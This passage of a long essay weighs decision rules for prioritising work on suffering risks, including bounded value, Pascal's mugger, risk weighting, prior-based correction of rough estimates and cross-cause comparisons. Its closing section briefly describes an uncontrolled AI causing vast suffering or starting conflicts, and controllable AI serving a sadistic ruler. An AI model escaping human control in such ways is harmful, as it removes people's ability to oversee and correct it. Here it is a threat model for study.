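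Tail discounting removes the very worst s-risks, which matters a lot if suffering has a heavy-tailed distribution. In the four-factor lognormal example, where the plausible range spanned 11.6 orders of magnitude, discarding the worst 1 in 100,000 futures removes more than 99.99% of the expected suffering. Discarding only the worst one in a million leaves six or seven times as much expected suffering, still less than 0.1% of the original total. The estimate then depends far less on futures that may be physically impossible, but it also depends on where someone puts the cut.

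Beckstead and Thomas note that the rule treats 10^80 people suffering for a year, at a probability just below its threshold, as no worse than one person suffering for an hour at a very slightly higher probability. They don't find this tenable, but they leave open the possibility that a vague threshold would soften the problem.

### Limiting how bad things can be

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. If the suffering of ten trillion beings is nearly as bad as any outcome can be, then adding more beings makes almost no difference, and no mugger can raise the stakes without limit. A cap also makes it much less important whether a future s-risk would affect 10^25 beings or 10^45, which is an advantage because nobody can know the number and estimates of the future population vary widely.

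For s-risk work, the result depends on how high the cap is. Sparing 1,000 beings for certain beats a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing an s-risk only if the cap is below the suffering of about 10 billion beings. People slaughter more land animals than that each year, so anyone who sets the cap that low would have to think that factory farming, if those animals suffer as badly, is already about as bad as anything could be. If the chance is 1 in 100 billion, the gamble is worth taking only if the cap is above the suffering of about 100 trillion beings, so rejecting it seems less extreme.

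Capping also weakens the case for focusing on the worst outcomes. Two s-risks near the cap count as almost equally bad, even if one affects a trillion times as many beings, so it makes sense to work on the more probable one. Suffering on a scale somewhat larger than today's could then matter more than the most extreme scenarios.

Beckstead and Thomas think a cap on badness is particularly hard to defend. Some philosophers hold that extra suffering becomes more urgent as it accumulates in one life, and some utilitarians that its importance stays the same, but they see little reason to think that it becomes less important. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides between a disaster and a pleasant day:

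| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10^10 people suffer for a year | one person has one enjoyable day |
| Option B | 10^80 people suffer for a year | one person has two enjoyable days |

If 10^10 sufferers are already close enough to the cap, option B is better, because the extra day counts for more than all the extra suffering. The probabilities here are ordinary, so the problem can't be caused by people's difficulty in thinking about tiny probabilities.

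A cap on how bad outcomes can be also faces the Egyptology objection in its most severe form. How much a new harm matters depends on how close the universe already is to the cap, and therefore on what happened in the distant past and in other galaxies. If the universe already contains enough suffering to be near the cap, ending the worst suffering on Earth would achieve almost nothing. People who are mainly concerned about suffering will probably find this the least acceptable way to avoid fanaticism.

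### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, would rather keep expected value theory and show that it doesn't require Pascal to pay. They continue Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal says that the chance of the mugger keeping a promise falls as fast as the number of promised happy days rises. The mugger responds that his boss has arranged for 2^*n* colleagues to silently make the same promise whenever the mugger offers *n* days, which makes the expected reward infinite. Pascal could choose a probability that falls faster, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

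A stranger asks Pascal what might happen if he refuses to give the mugger his wallet. One of the mugger's companions might be so impressed that he gives Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss. This is extremely unlikely, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The two possibilities cancel, so Pascal keeps his money. The request itself is also evidence against the mugger, since someone with such powers would hardly need a wallet.

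Hiller and Hasan's rule lets you disregard a tiny chance when you notice a matching chance on the other side that you had overlooked, not because the chance is small. The mugger tries to exploit the rule by pointing out that he might knock Pascal out at any one of countless instants, each with a negligible probability. Pascal still steps back, because moving away lowers the chance at every instant and no matching danger appears on the other side. Splitting a risk into tiny parts doesn't let you ignore it under this rule, as it would under a simple threshold.

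Applying this rule to s-risks requires a judgment about each project. Keeping a sadistic person out of power makes some terrible futures less likely for reasons that don't apply equally to doing nothing, so it has no obvious symmetrical counterpart. Buying a stranger a pint to save humanity probably has one. Hiller and Hasan limit their reply to long-term risks with such counterparts, and they think at least some of the risks in Balfour's article have them.

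Their approach seems right about muggers, but it is less useful when the probabilities on the two sides only roughly match. Beckstead and Thomas raise the problem for infinite payoffs, where the slightest difference between the probabilities would settle the decision. With finite but astronomical stakes, a tiny difference can matter almost as much. If a project has a 10 in 100 million chance of preventing an s-risk and a 9 in 100 million chance of causing one, the difference is 1 in 100 million, and multiplying that by 10^25 beings still gives 10^17. The approach works only when the person has no reason to think that one side is more likely.

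### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Some decision theorists think that rational people may care about risk itself. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, someone can give extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. An outcome's weight is

*r*(chance of doing at least this well) − *r*(chance of doing better),

where *r* is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the weights are ordinary probabilities and the theory reduces to expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the person is averse to risk.

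In the earlier expected value example, an s-risk had a 1% chance and expected suffering was 10.49 units. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the s-risk's weight almost doubles to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, and the risk-weighted total is about 20.6 units. In general, this kind of rule multiplies a small probability of the worst outcome by about the exponent of *r*. Doubling the weight of s-risks is a small change compared with the uncertainty about their probability, which spans orders of magnitude.

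Unlikely good outcomes lose far more weight than unlikely bad ones gain. With the same *r*, a 1 in 100,000 chance of the best possible future is weighted like a 1 in 10 billion chance. Risk aversion therefore helps s-risk work mostly by reducing the value of rival projects that depend on a very good but unlikely future.

A philosopher writing on an effective altruism forum uses this theory to challenge the priority many longtermists give to preventing extinction. The essay compares four futures in units of one year of extremely happy life:

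| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10^19 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | almost 99% | 10^11 |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10^4 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10^19 |

Preventing extinction makes each of the other futures more likely in proportion. By expected value this is clearly good, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. But a moderately risk-averse person with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5 is indifferent between about 35 units of a good for sure and an even chance of 100 or nothing. For that person, the happy future has a weight of about 1 in 32 million and the miserable one about 1 in 7 million, so the ranking reverses. The essay concludes that such a person should think it better to hasten extinction than to prevent it.

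Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory. One commenter says that ordinary people would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million risk of dystopia when a wonderful future is much more likely. The writer replies that expected value also has counterintuitive results over such long periods, such as forgoing a million lives now for a 1 in 10^14 improvement in the chance of a billion-year future. The essay's conclusion also depends on there being only two ways to spend the money, one that promotes survival and one that works against it. Someone who wants to avoid the miserable future could instead try to prevent it directly, without affecting the good futures. Risk weighting makes that work about 1.5 times as valuable in this model.

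The result is also sensitive to the 1 in 10 million figure. If the miserable future were 1,000 times less likely, the loss of the mediocre future would outweigh it, and preventing extinction would be better for anyone with a moderate aversion to risk. The writer says that more risk-averse people would still reach the original conclusion at lower probabilities, but with these figures the exponent would have to be over 400. How much risk people are willing to take is not evidence about which probability is right.

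Buchak's theory doesn't avoid fanaticism either. Beckstead and Thomas explain that it still gives tiny probabilities some positive weight, so a large enough payoff can make up for a tiny probability unless utility has a limit. With suffering, risk aversion makes people slightly more willing to give up a sure good to avoid a remote catastrophe.

### Wanting to make a difference

People can also be averse to the risk that their own efforts achieve nothing or cause harm. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which introduces a series of reports by that research organization, distinguishes this from wanting to avoid the worst states of the world. Someone who is afraid of terrible futures has a reason to accept long odds of preventing one. Someone who is afraid of wasting her career has a reason to refuse them. (The organization also considers aversion to probabilities that are themselves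 uncertain.)

One of its models applies Buchak's weights to the difference a donation makes. A person might choose a gamble to save 1,000 people over saving ten for certain only if the chance of success were at least 3%. If *r* is a power function, its exponent is then about 1.3, and her 1 in 10 million chance of preventing an s-risk counts as about 1 in 1.6 billion. An s-risk with 10^25 victims easily outweighs this reduction, so this attitude alone doesn't prevent fanaticism.

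The possibility of causing harm changes the result much more. Suppose her work also has a 1 in 100 million chance of bringing about an s-risk of the same size. Expected value still favors the work, since it is ten times as likely to help as to harm. But her aversion raises the weight of the harm to about 1 in 76 million and lowers the weight of the benefit, so the harm counts about 20 times as much as the benefit. The work would have to be roughly 200 times as likely to help as to harm to be worthwhile. For the whole field, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the required ratio is about 50. A group can therefore have reason to do work that each of its members has reason to avoid.

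This attitude can also lead someone to make every good result for the world less likely. In Wilkinson's example, the gamble gave a better chance of reaching any given total once the background was included, but someone who looks only at her own contribution can turn it down. That seems a strange choice for someone whose aim is to help others. It may be reasonable for a donor who wants evidence that her money did something, but then she is giving partly for reassurance.

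### Comparing causes under different attitudes

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* applies these attitudes to real and hypothetical projects, including distributing malaria nets, lobbying for road safety laws, campaigning to free hens from cages and improving conditions for farmed shrimp. Two hypothetical projects aim to prevent existential catastrophes. One is more likely to work and less likely to backfire. The other has higher expected value, but it is less likely to have any effect, and any effect it has is less certain to be good.

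| Attitude | Riskier project against existential catastrophe | Safer project |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or averse to the worst outcomes, with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years | 5 to 100 times as cost-effective as the best animal projects | same range |
| Neutral, with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years | about as cost-effective as the best animal projects | about the same |
| Slightly averse to making no difference | worse than doing nothing | still worthwhile |
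| Moderately averse to making no difference | worse than doing nothing | no longer worthwhile |

Someone who requires at least a 3% chance in the gamble above would not donate to either project. The assumed duration of the effects also matters a great deal, even for people with no aversion to risk.

Campaigns for hens did best under most attitudes. Under nearly every attitude and degree of aversion, they averted over ten times as much suffering as malaria nets. They came out harmful in only one model, at the highest level of aversion tested, where a small chance that they are bad for hens outweighed the likely benefit. These comparisons rely on Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer compared with humans, so they are not neutral between moral views.

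None of these projects was about s-risks. S-risk work probably resembles the riskier project most closely, since it has a small chance of success and could do either good or harm, so even a slight aversion to making no difference could rule it out. S-risk work with a clear, direct effect might do better. The ranking also depends on whether the beings involved are sentient. Rethink Priorities' *The risks and rewards of prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* finds that aversion to having no effect favors helping humans over shrimp, because money spent on shrimp is wasted if they aren't sentient. Aversion to the worst outcomes favors shrimp, because there are so many of them that their suffering would be terrible if it were real. Digital minds raise the same conflict, with larger numbers and probably less evidence of sentience.

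### Choosing without knowing which rule is right

Many people won't be certain of any of these rules, and a natural response is to give each one some credence and maximize expected utility across them. Beckstead and Thomas show that this leads straight back to recklessness. They assume that each theory ranks gambles by expected utility, that the person's own preferences do too, and that she prefers an option if one theory favors it and none opposes it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

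*u* = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + α*ₙu**ₙ*, with every α above zero.

If any of these functions has no upper limit, the sum doesn't either (unless the theories happen to cancel out), and the person is reckless. This is true however little credence she has in the reckless theory, provided it isn't zero. The same would hold for suffering without a lower limit.

One alternative is to act on the theory you find most plausible and ignore the rest. This avoids fanaticism, but it can leave a theory with 49% credence no influence. Rethink Priorities gives influence to more views in a fund it launched in 2026, which divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Its model uses 14 worldviews, each combining moral views, a way of discounting the future and an attitude to risk. According to a staff member, if a worldview gives meaningfully more than zero weight to effects more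 than 500 years away, the catastrophic-risk funds tend to dominate its scores. Some of the 14 give the far future no weight, so the overall split doesn't depend on a single view of how much the far future matters.

A method like this has to give up one of Beckstead and Thomas's assumptions, most likely the use of expected utility across theories. That seems an acceptable loss. If a funder divided her money in proportion to her credences, and had 10% credence in a view that puts s-risks above everything else, s-risk work would get 10% of her budget whether the future held 10^25 victims or 10^45. If she added up the theories' values instead, s-risk work could get nearly all of the money.

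## Should shaky estimates be corrected before they are compared?

An estimate may need correcting before anyone applies a decision rule to it. Anyone who makes many rough estimates and picks the highest will tend to pick one that is too high, and the rougher the estimates, the bigger the mistake. Someone who corrects for this can still maximize expected value and reach much less extreme conclusions about s-risks. But the size of the correction depends on what they think projects usually achieve, and plausible assumptions about that give answers that differ by nine orders of magnitude.

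### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an analyst estimates the value of three projects that are in fact equally good. Her estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. Picking the project with the highest estimate favors projects she has overestimated, so her choice turns out, on average, 0.85 units worse than she expected. With 30 equally good projects, the average shortfall is about two units. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most.

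The optimizer's curse is weaker when the projects differ more in true value. In Smith and Winkler's corrected simulation (2007), when the true values of the three projects are one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 units and the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time. When they are three units apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07 units and she picks the best project 98% of the time.

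The curse doesn't always lead to a worse choice. A statistician who found the same bias independently explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is overoptimism rather than bad decisions. If all the estimates are equally rough, the project with the highest estimate is still the best bet, but the analyst should expect less from it than estimated.

Choices go wrong when some estimates are much rougher than others. A commenter on a forum post, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One is correctly labeled 50. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest is 60. The box labeled 60 looks like the best choice, but all nine contain 45 coins each.

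In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator who ranks 15 well-evidenced projects and 15 speculative ones. The true values in both groups have a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, but the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 for the well-evidenced projects and 200 for the speculative ones. An evaluator who trusts the highest estimate chooses a speculative project 93% of the time, and about 70% of her choices are wrong. She would save nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative projects.

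S-risks are among the most speculative causes. Suppose someone compares 30 equally good causes, and the errors in her estimates have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The cause that looks best will typically look about a million times better than it is.

As titotal notes, errors that several estimates share do less harm to a ranking. Estimates for both s-risks and extinction depend on the size of the future population, so a mistake about that number moves both in the same direction. The same mistake distorts any comparison with malaria nets much more, because most of the case for nets doesn't depend on the future population.

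### Karnofsky's adjustment

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior, meaning what you expected before seeing the estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the same idea to donations in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011).

Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. He describes a beer website that handles small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. The same formula would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70.

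For projects, Karnofsky assumes that the prior and the error both follow bell curves. Let the prior have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that 0 stands for an average project and 1 for a project that is one standard deviation better. Let the estimate be *X*, with an error of standard deviation *s*. The corrected value is an average of the two numbers, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/*s*², so the result is

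(0 × 1 + *X* × 1/*s*²) / (1 + 1/*s*²) = *X* / (1 + *s*²).

The same formula works well in titotal's simulation. The formula multiplies estimates for well-evidenced projects by 0.8 and estimates for speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high to be chosen. With this correction, the evaluator chooses correctly 75% of the time.

A mugger's claim, or a very rough calculation, could easily be wrong by as much as the estimate itself. Karnofsky therefore sets the error, *s*, equal to the estimate, *X*, which makes the corrected value *X*/(*X*² + 1). An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, the highest value this formula can give. An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and one of 1,000 to about 0.001. These larger estimates get smaller corrected values because they contain less information. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 is almost equally compatible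 with true values of 0, 1 and 2, so it gives almost no reason to favor one of them over another.

Karnofsky's formula reduces estimates much more than people tend to by feel. Someone who gives a mugger's claim a 99.99% chance of being worthless may think she is being very cautious. But she still values it at a ten-thousandth of the claimed value *X*, which the mugger can make as large as he likes. Under Karnofsky's formula, he gains nothing by raising *X*.

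The philosopher Toby Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate. In a comment on a follow-up post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, he suggested half the estimate or its square root as alternatives. These are the corrected values:

| Estimate *X* | Error = *X* | Error = *X*/2 | Error = √*X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
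| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.999 |

If the error is half the estimate, very large claims still end up with almost no value. If the error is the square root of the estimate, the corrected value keeps rising towards 1 as the estimate grows. Karnofsky replied that a back-of-the-envelope estimate has about the same chance of being worthless whatever its size, which requires the error to grow in proportion to the estimate. That seems right for a claim made by a Pascal's mugger, but it is less obvious for an s-risk estimate that went up because astronomers found more stars.

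The follow-up post also explains why independent evidence is valuable. If four equally rough estimates agree and are independent, their combined error is *X*/2, which raises the highest possible corrected value from 0.5 to 1.

Karnofsky objects to treating the output of a rough formula as if it were an expected value. Ord pointed out that this is not an argument against maximizing expected value.

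### How much depends on the prior

Carl Shulman, another commenter on the GiveWell follow-up, argued that a bell-shaped prior leads to absurd conclusions. Such a prior gives a project seven standard deviations above the median a probability of about one in hundreds of billions. Someone who held it could never accept that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities in rich ones, or that eradicating smallpox did far more good than typical projects. However strong the evidence, she would think it more likely that the data were wrong or faked.

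Shulman calls one consequence of the prior the "Charity Doomsday Argument". Tracking most of the largest near-Earth asteroids cost only a few million dollars a year. If humanity has a long and populous future, that money did immense good. The prior implies that no project does that much good, so humanity almost certainly has no such future. Shulman finds it implausible that we could learn from a prior about charities whether people will ever colonize space. He thinks a lognormal prior has the same problem to a lesser degree.

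Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior on lives saved is unreasonable, but he defended a lognormal one. The same formula then applies to the logarithm of a project's value. Suppose the median project is worth 1 and the prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about two thirds of projects are worth between 0.1 and 10. Somebody estimates that a project is worth 10^12, with an error of three orders of magnitude. The logarithm of the estimate is 12, and the corrected logarithm is 12/(1 + 3²) = 1.2, so the corrected median is 10^1.2, or about 16.

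The corrected value is still uncertain by about 0.95 orders of magnitude, and high values pull up the average, so its mean is about 170. For the same reason, the average project under this prior is worth about 14. The expected value of a project estimated at a trillion is therefore only about 12 times that of a project picked at random.

With a lognormal prior and a fixed error, a larger estimate always has a larger corrected value, but the corrected value grows very slowly. Raising the estimate from 10^12 to 10^22 multiplies the corrected value by only ten.

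The correction depends enormously on the spread of the prior. The table keeps the estimate at 10^12 and its error at three orders of magnitude:

| Spread of the prior (orders of magnitude) | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 170 |
| 2 | 4,900 | 7.6 million |
| 3 | 1 million | 150 billion |

The same thing happens with s-risks. In the earlier example, one person's 1 in 10 million chance of sparing 10^25 beings looks 10^15 times as good as sparing 1,000 beings for certain. Suppose that sparing 1,000 beings is a typical project, and that the error in the estimate is 3.5 orders of magnitude, as in the four-factor model of future suffering. If the prior has a spread of one order of magnitude, the corrected mean is about 160 times the value of the typical project. If the spread is three orders, it is about two trillion times. Someone who corrects her estimate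 still has to defend her choice of prior, which affects the result more than most of the facts she could look up.

A very large estimate can stay very large after correction, even if the evaluator is fairly confident in a narrow prior. Suppose she is 90% confident that the right spread is one order of magnitude and gives a 10% chance to three orders. An estimate of 10^12 is much less likely under the narrow prior, so seeing one should raise the probability she gives the wide prior to about 67%. Her corrected mean is then about 100 billion.

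This calculation treats the estimate as a measurement, which would probably have been lower if the truth were lower. A mugger would name the same figure whatever the truth was, so his number shouldn't change anyone's prior. S-risk estimates may fall between these two cases, since researchers chose to study these scenarios partly because of their scale.

### What could justify a prior

To set a prior, you need a reference class, or group of similar cases. Even for ordinary charities, it isn't clear which group to use. Karnofsky asks whether a charity that treats parasitic worm infections belongs with other deworming charities, all health charities, or everything people do for altruistic reasons.

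David Barry, who commented on the GiveWell essay, showed how much the correction depends on how widely charities are assumed to vary in cost-effectiveness. He started from an estimate that some charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, save a life for about $100. Assuming this figure is in the top 5% for such charities, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, and for about $260 if they span only one. These results differ 17-fold, even though researchers can at least try to measure the cost-effectiveness of these charities.

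Karnofsky's solution is to rely on intuition. He thinks his brain draws on many reference classes at once, and that a formal prior limited to what he could name and justify might be much less accurate. He admits that this can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe. titotal objects that a ranking by gut feeling also contains errors, possibly larger ones, so the top-ranked option is still overrated. GiveWell compromises in the disputed case of deworming by multiplying the estimated benefit by 0.13, because almost all the evidence for it comes from follow-ups to a single experiment, while there are no experiments on s-risks.

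Past successes can show that a prior is too narrow. For example, a prior that makes smallpox eradication or asteroid tracking nearly impossible must be wrong. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results*, a post about the same kind of correction, says that heavy corrections only make sense if the true differences between projects are about as large as the errors. That will almost never be true if a few projects are vastly better than the rest. But the errors in s-risk estimates are probably heavy-tailed too, which makes overestimates at the top of a ranking worse.

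Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* models how to interpret forecasts that become less certain the further ahead they reach. If uncertainty grows faster than the stakes, an action with smaller but more certain effects may be better. Applying the model requires an estimate of how quickly forecasts get worse, and there are no track records for forecasts over the centuries that matter for s-risks.

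It may be better to correct each part of an s-risk estimate separately. Many small groups have tried to change the course of large events, and their record could support a prior about how often such attempts work. That record is not evidence about how many beings could exist in the future, which depends on physics and technology. Correcting the whole product against the record of charities mixes these two questions, which is how Shulman's doomsday argument begins.

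Correcting each estimate separately can leave extreme conclusions in place. Suppose someone looks at the record of past campaigns and lowers her estimated chance of preventing the s-risk from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 billion. With 10^25 beings at stake, she would still spare 10^15 beings in expectation, a trillion times as many as the sure alternative would.

### Baumann's smoothing argument

Large gaps between causes may also shrink because the cause that looks weaker could have effects nobody has thought of. Baumann argues this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact*. Suppose your best guess is that project A will spare a billion beings from suffering and project B only a thousand. If you have a 10% credence that B somehow reaches a billion beings too, its expected impact is

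0.1 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 100,000,900,

which is about a tenth of A's. (By "best guess" Baumann means the most likely value, not the expected value that Karnofsky wants to correct.) The size of the original gap hardly matters. If A reaches 10^50 beings, and there is a 10% chance that B does as well, A is still only about ten times as good.

The argument depends on the 10% credence. If the credence is 1%, the gap is a factor of 100, and at one in a million it is a factor of 500,000 in the example with a billion beings. Baumann defends substantial credences by listing basic unanswered questions, such as which beings are conscious, whether there are many universes, and whether one person's choices are correlated with those of others. The answer to any of these could mean that an ordinary project has astronomical effects, and he thinks few people can be 99% sure that none of them would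 overturn their ranking.

He allows that A may really be a million times better than B, because the argument is only about what to expect when we don't know how they compare. He treats the argument as a heuristic that may fail for very different activities, such as AI safety research and playing video games. It doesn't apply when someone is unsure about a hypothesis but has good reason to think her actions matter more if it is true. The ratio can also be enormous if B's good and bad effects nearly cancel, leaving its expected impact close to zero.

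Baumann credits Max Daniel with the objection that uncertainty can also create a large gap between A and B, not just close one as in Baumann's example. Suppose B reaches 1,000 beings, and we don't know whether A reaches 1,000 or 10^50. Then A is better by dozens of orders of magnitude as long as the higher figure has a non-negligible probability. Baumann replies that this only works if we are certain that B can't also reach 10^50 beings.

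His reply seems right, but it doesn't restore the tenfold figure. If both projects have some chance of affecting the same enormous number of beings, that number cancels out, leaving the ratio of the two chances. Suppose a researcher has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing an s-risk. Distributing malaria nets might also help prevent it, perhaps because healthier societies cooperate better. If the chance of that is 1 in 100 million, the s-risk work is about ten times as good, and if it is 1 in 10 trillion, the s-risk work is about a million times as good.

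Baumann's 10% assumes that accidental effects are a tenth as likely to succeed as deliberate effort, which is a high estimate. But nobody has much evidence for the figure of a million either. The argument shows that a gap of 10^15 requires an extremely confident claim about how little everything else matters, and that the number of beings at stake can't justify this claim.

### The two-envelopes problem

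Baumann mentions in a footnote that comparisons like this can run into the two-envelopes problem. In the standard puzzle, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. If yours contains *x*, the other seems equally likely to contain 2*x* or *x*/2, so its expected value is 1.25*x* and you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back.

Comparing projects can produce the same paradox. Suppose project A is equally likely to be 1,000 times as good as project B or a thousandth as good. A is worth about 500 on average in units of B, but B is also worth about 500 on average in units of A. Each project seems far better than the other because the value of the unit differs between the two possibilities.

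Comparing the number of beings spared instead of the ratios solves this case. If A spares 1,000 beings and B spares one in the first possibility, and the numbers are reversed in the second, the projects are equally good. But if A spares a million beings and B spares a billion in the second possibility, B is about 1,000 times as good in expectation, even though the ratios are the same.

When it's uncertain how much different beings' suffering matters, though, the comparison can depend on whose suffering is the unit. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a minute of a digital mind's suffering matters as much as a minute of a human's or a thousandth as much. If she keeps the human minute fixed, the digital minute is worth about 0.5 human minutes on average. If she keeps the digital minute fixed, a human minute is worth about 500 digital minutes on average, which makes a digital minute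 worth about 0.002 human minutes. The answers differ by a factor of 250, and no fact about the world determines which unit to keep fixed. Anyone who compares s-risks involving digital minds with human problems has to choose one, and it would help if they published their choice.

### Do charities really differ by more than 100 times?

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues that charities rarely differ by more than a factor of 10 to 100 in expected value per dollar, and usually by less within a single field. He leaves out extremes such as a charity that burns its donations, and he means the expected value someone would estimate after studying a charity for years.

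One of his arguments is that side effects can narrow the gap between charities. Suppose charity A's main effect is worth 1,000 per dollar and charity B's is worth 1. A also has side effects worth 10, 40 and −20, while B's are worth 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is about 147 times as good as B instead of 1,000 times.

Another argument is that people move between causes. Suppose 5% of the people who join a campaign for farm animals later move to s-risk work. Recruiting someone to the campaign is then worth about 5% as much as recruiting them directly to s-risk work, even if the campaign achieves nothing else. Tomasik also expects that an outstanding charity would find other donors, so an extra dollar from you does less than it seems to. He concedes that large claims are slightly more plausible for causes that rest on unusual values, including concern for the far future,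 because fewer people work on them, and s-risks fit that description quite well.

A blogger at Philosophy for Programmers replied in *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* that effects often multiply instead of adding. He simulated charities with ten qualities, each scored at random between 0 and 10. If the scores add up, nearly all charities end up close to 50. If they multiply, the charities differ by many orders of magnitude. He also argues that if total impact is the direct effect *D* times a side-effect factor *F*, then

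E[*DF*] = E[*D*] × E[*F*],

so a charity with 1,000 times the direct effect has 1,000 times the total impact. But this equation requires *D* and *F* to be uncorrelated, and the conclusion requires *F* to have the same average for both charities.

Tomasik answered in the comments that a charity's skills can multiply together, but its effects on the world mostly add. If the goodness of the world is its level of peace times its level of philosophical progress, and a charity raises each by a millionth, nearly all of the improvement is the sum of the two gains. The interaction between them contributes only about a trillionth. The blogger responded that side effects could still scale with direct work, since handing out twice as many bednets should lead to twice as many extra years of schooling.

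Both seem partly right. An s-risk estimate multiplies several uncertain factors, so direct effects could easily differ by many orders of magnitude. But people and money also move between causes, which adds to the total effect and puts a minimum on how much other work is worth. If that minimum is 1% of the value of s-risk work, s-risk work can't be more than 100 times as good, however many beings the future holds. The minimum only holds if these side effects help on balance, and they might not, since a campaign could also draw people away from s-risk work.

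Comparing causes is still worthwhile when the gap between them is smaller. In Baumann's example, someone with ten years to improve the world could spend eight of them finding a project ten times as good as her current one, and still achieve twice as much in the remaining two as she would have by staying with her current project for all ten.

If the gap between two problems is only tenfold, personal fit can change which one someone should work on. If s-risk work were 10^15 times as good as anything else, everyone should do it, however bad at it they were. If it is ten times as good, someone who would be 20 times as effective at improving the lives of farm animals as at reducing s-risks should work on farm animals instead. 80,000 Hours considers two problems close if they differ by a factor of ten.

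## Can we tell whether an action raises or lowers the risk?

Knowing how much is at stake doesn't help someone who can't tell whether an action raises or lowers the risk. Suppose a project changes the probability of an s-risk with 10^25 victims by one in a billion. In expectation, it either spares 10^16 beings or adds 10^16 victims, depending on whether it lowers or raises the probability. If the s-risk had a thousand times as many victims, both figures would be a thousand times larger, but it would be just as unclear whether the project makes things better or worse on balance. Shrinking a rough estimate to correct for its size doesn't help either, because its sign stays the same.

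### Seat belts and parking lots

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), Tomasik recalls a conversation from 2005 in which a friend objected that every action has a million consequences. Tomasik answered that the unknown ones cancel out. Safer seat belts prevent injuries, he said, and their long-run side effects could equally be good or bad, so they are good in expectation. Eight years later he imagined continuing the conversation with his younger self, who changes his mind each time he hears of another side effect:

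| Effect of safer seat belts | Verdict once it is included |
|---|---|
| Fewer injuries and deaths | good |
| More people alive, each eating over a thousand chickens and even more fish | bad |
| More driving, so more parking lots on land where wild animals would have lived short lives and died painfully | good |
| More greenhouse gases and political instability, which make compromise in the far future harder | bad |
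| Fewer early deaths, so people feel safer and think further ahead | perhaps good again |

After each row, the younger Tomasik assumes that everything not yet mentioned cancels out, so his conclusion depends on where he stops. Tomasik uses the example to criticize donors who fund only projects with rigorous evidence. A trial can show that bednets prevent malaria, but it can't show whether preventing malaria is good once all the later effects are included.

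The dialogue is a little unfair to the younger Tomasik, because his verdict should flip each time only if the new effect outweighs all the earlier ones combined. He could have estimated every effect he knew of and added them up. But the effects on the far future are probably the largest, and he knows the least about them.

### AI alignment

Work that might directly prevent s-risks has the same problem. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and the Center on Long-Term Risk gives several reasons to expect it to reduce s-risks. An AI that nobody controls might cause vast suffering as a side effect of its goals and be especially willing to start conflicts. Keeping AI under control would also give people a better chance to think carefully before settling space.

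The Center nevertheless thinks alignment work is unlikely to reduce s-risks reliably. An AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life and do little about the suffering in it. A controllable AI would also be more useful to a sadistic ruler. Work that nearly succeeds could cause a near miss, like OpenAI's bug but on a far larger scale.

The same research program could raise the risk when the field is immature and lower it when the field is almost finished. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an uncontrolled AI leads to an s-risk 2% of the time, a nearly aligned one 5% of the time, and a fully aligned one 0.5% of the time. Moving one percentage point of probability from "uncontrolled" to "nearly aligned" would raise the total risk by 0.03 percentage points, while moving one from "nearly aligned" to "fully aligned" would lower it by 0.045. If the figure for nearly aligned AI were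 between the other two, both steps would lower the risk, but nobody has any data on how often uncontrolled or nearly aligned AI leads to an s-risk.

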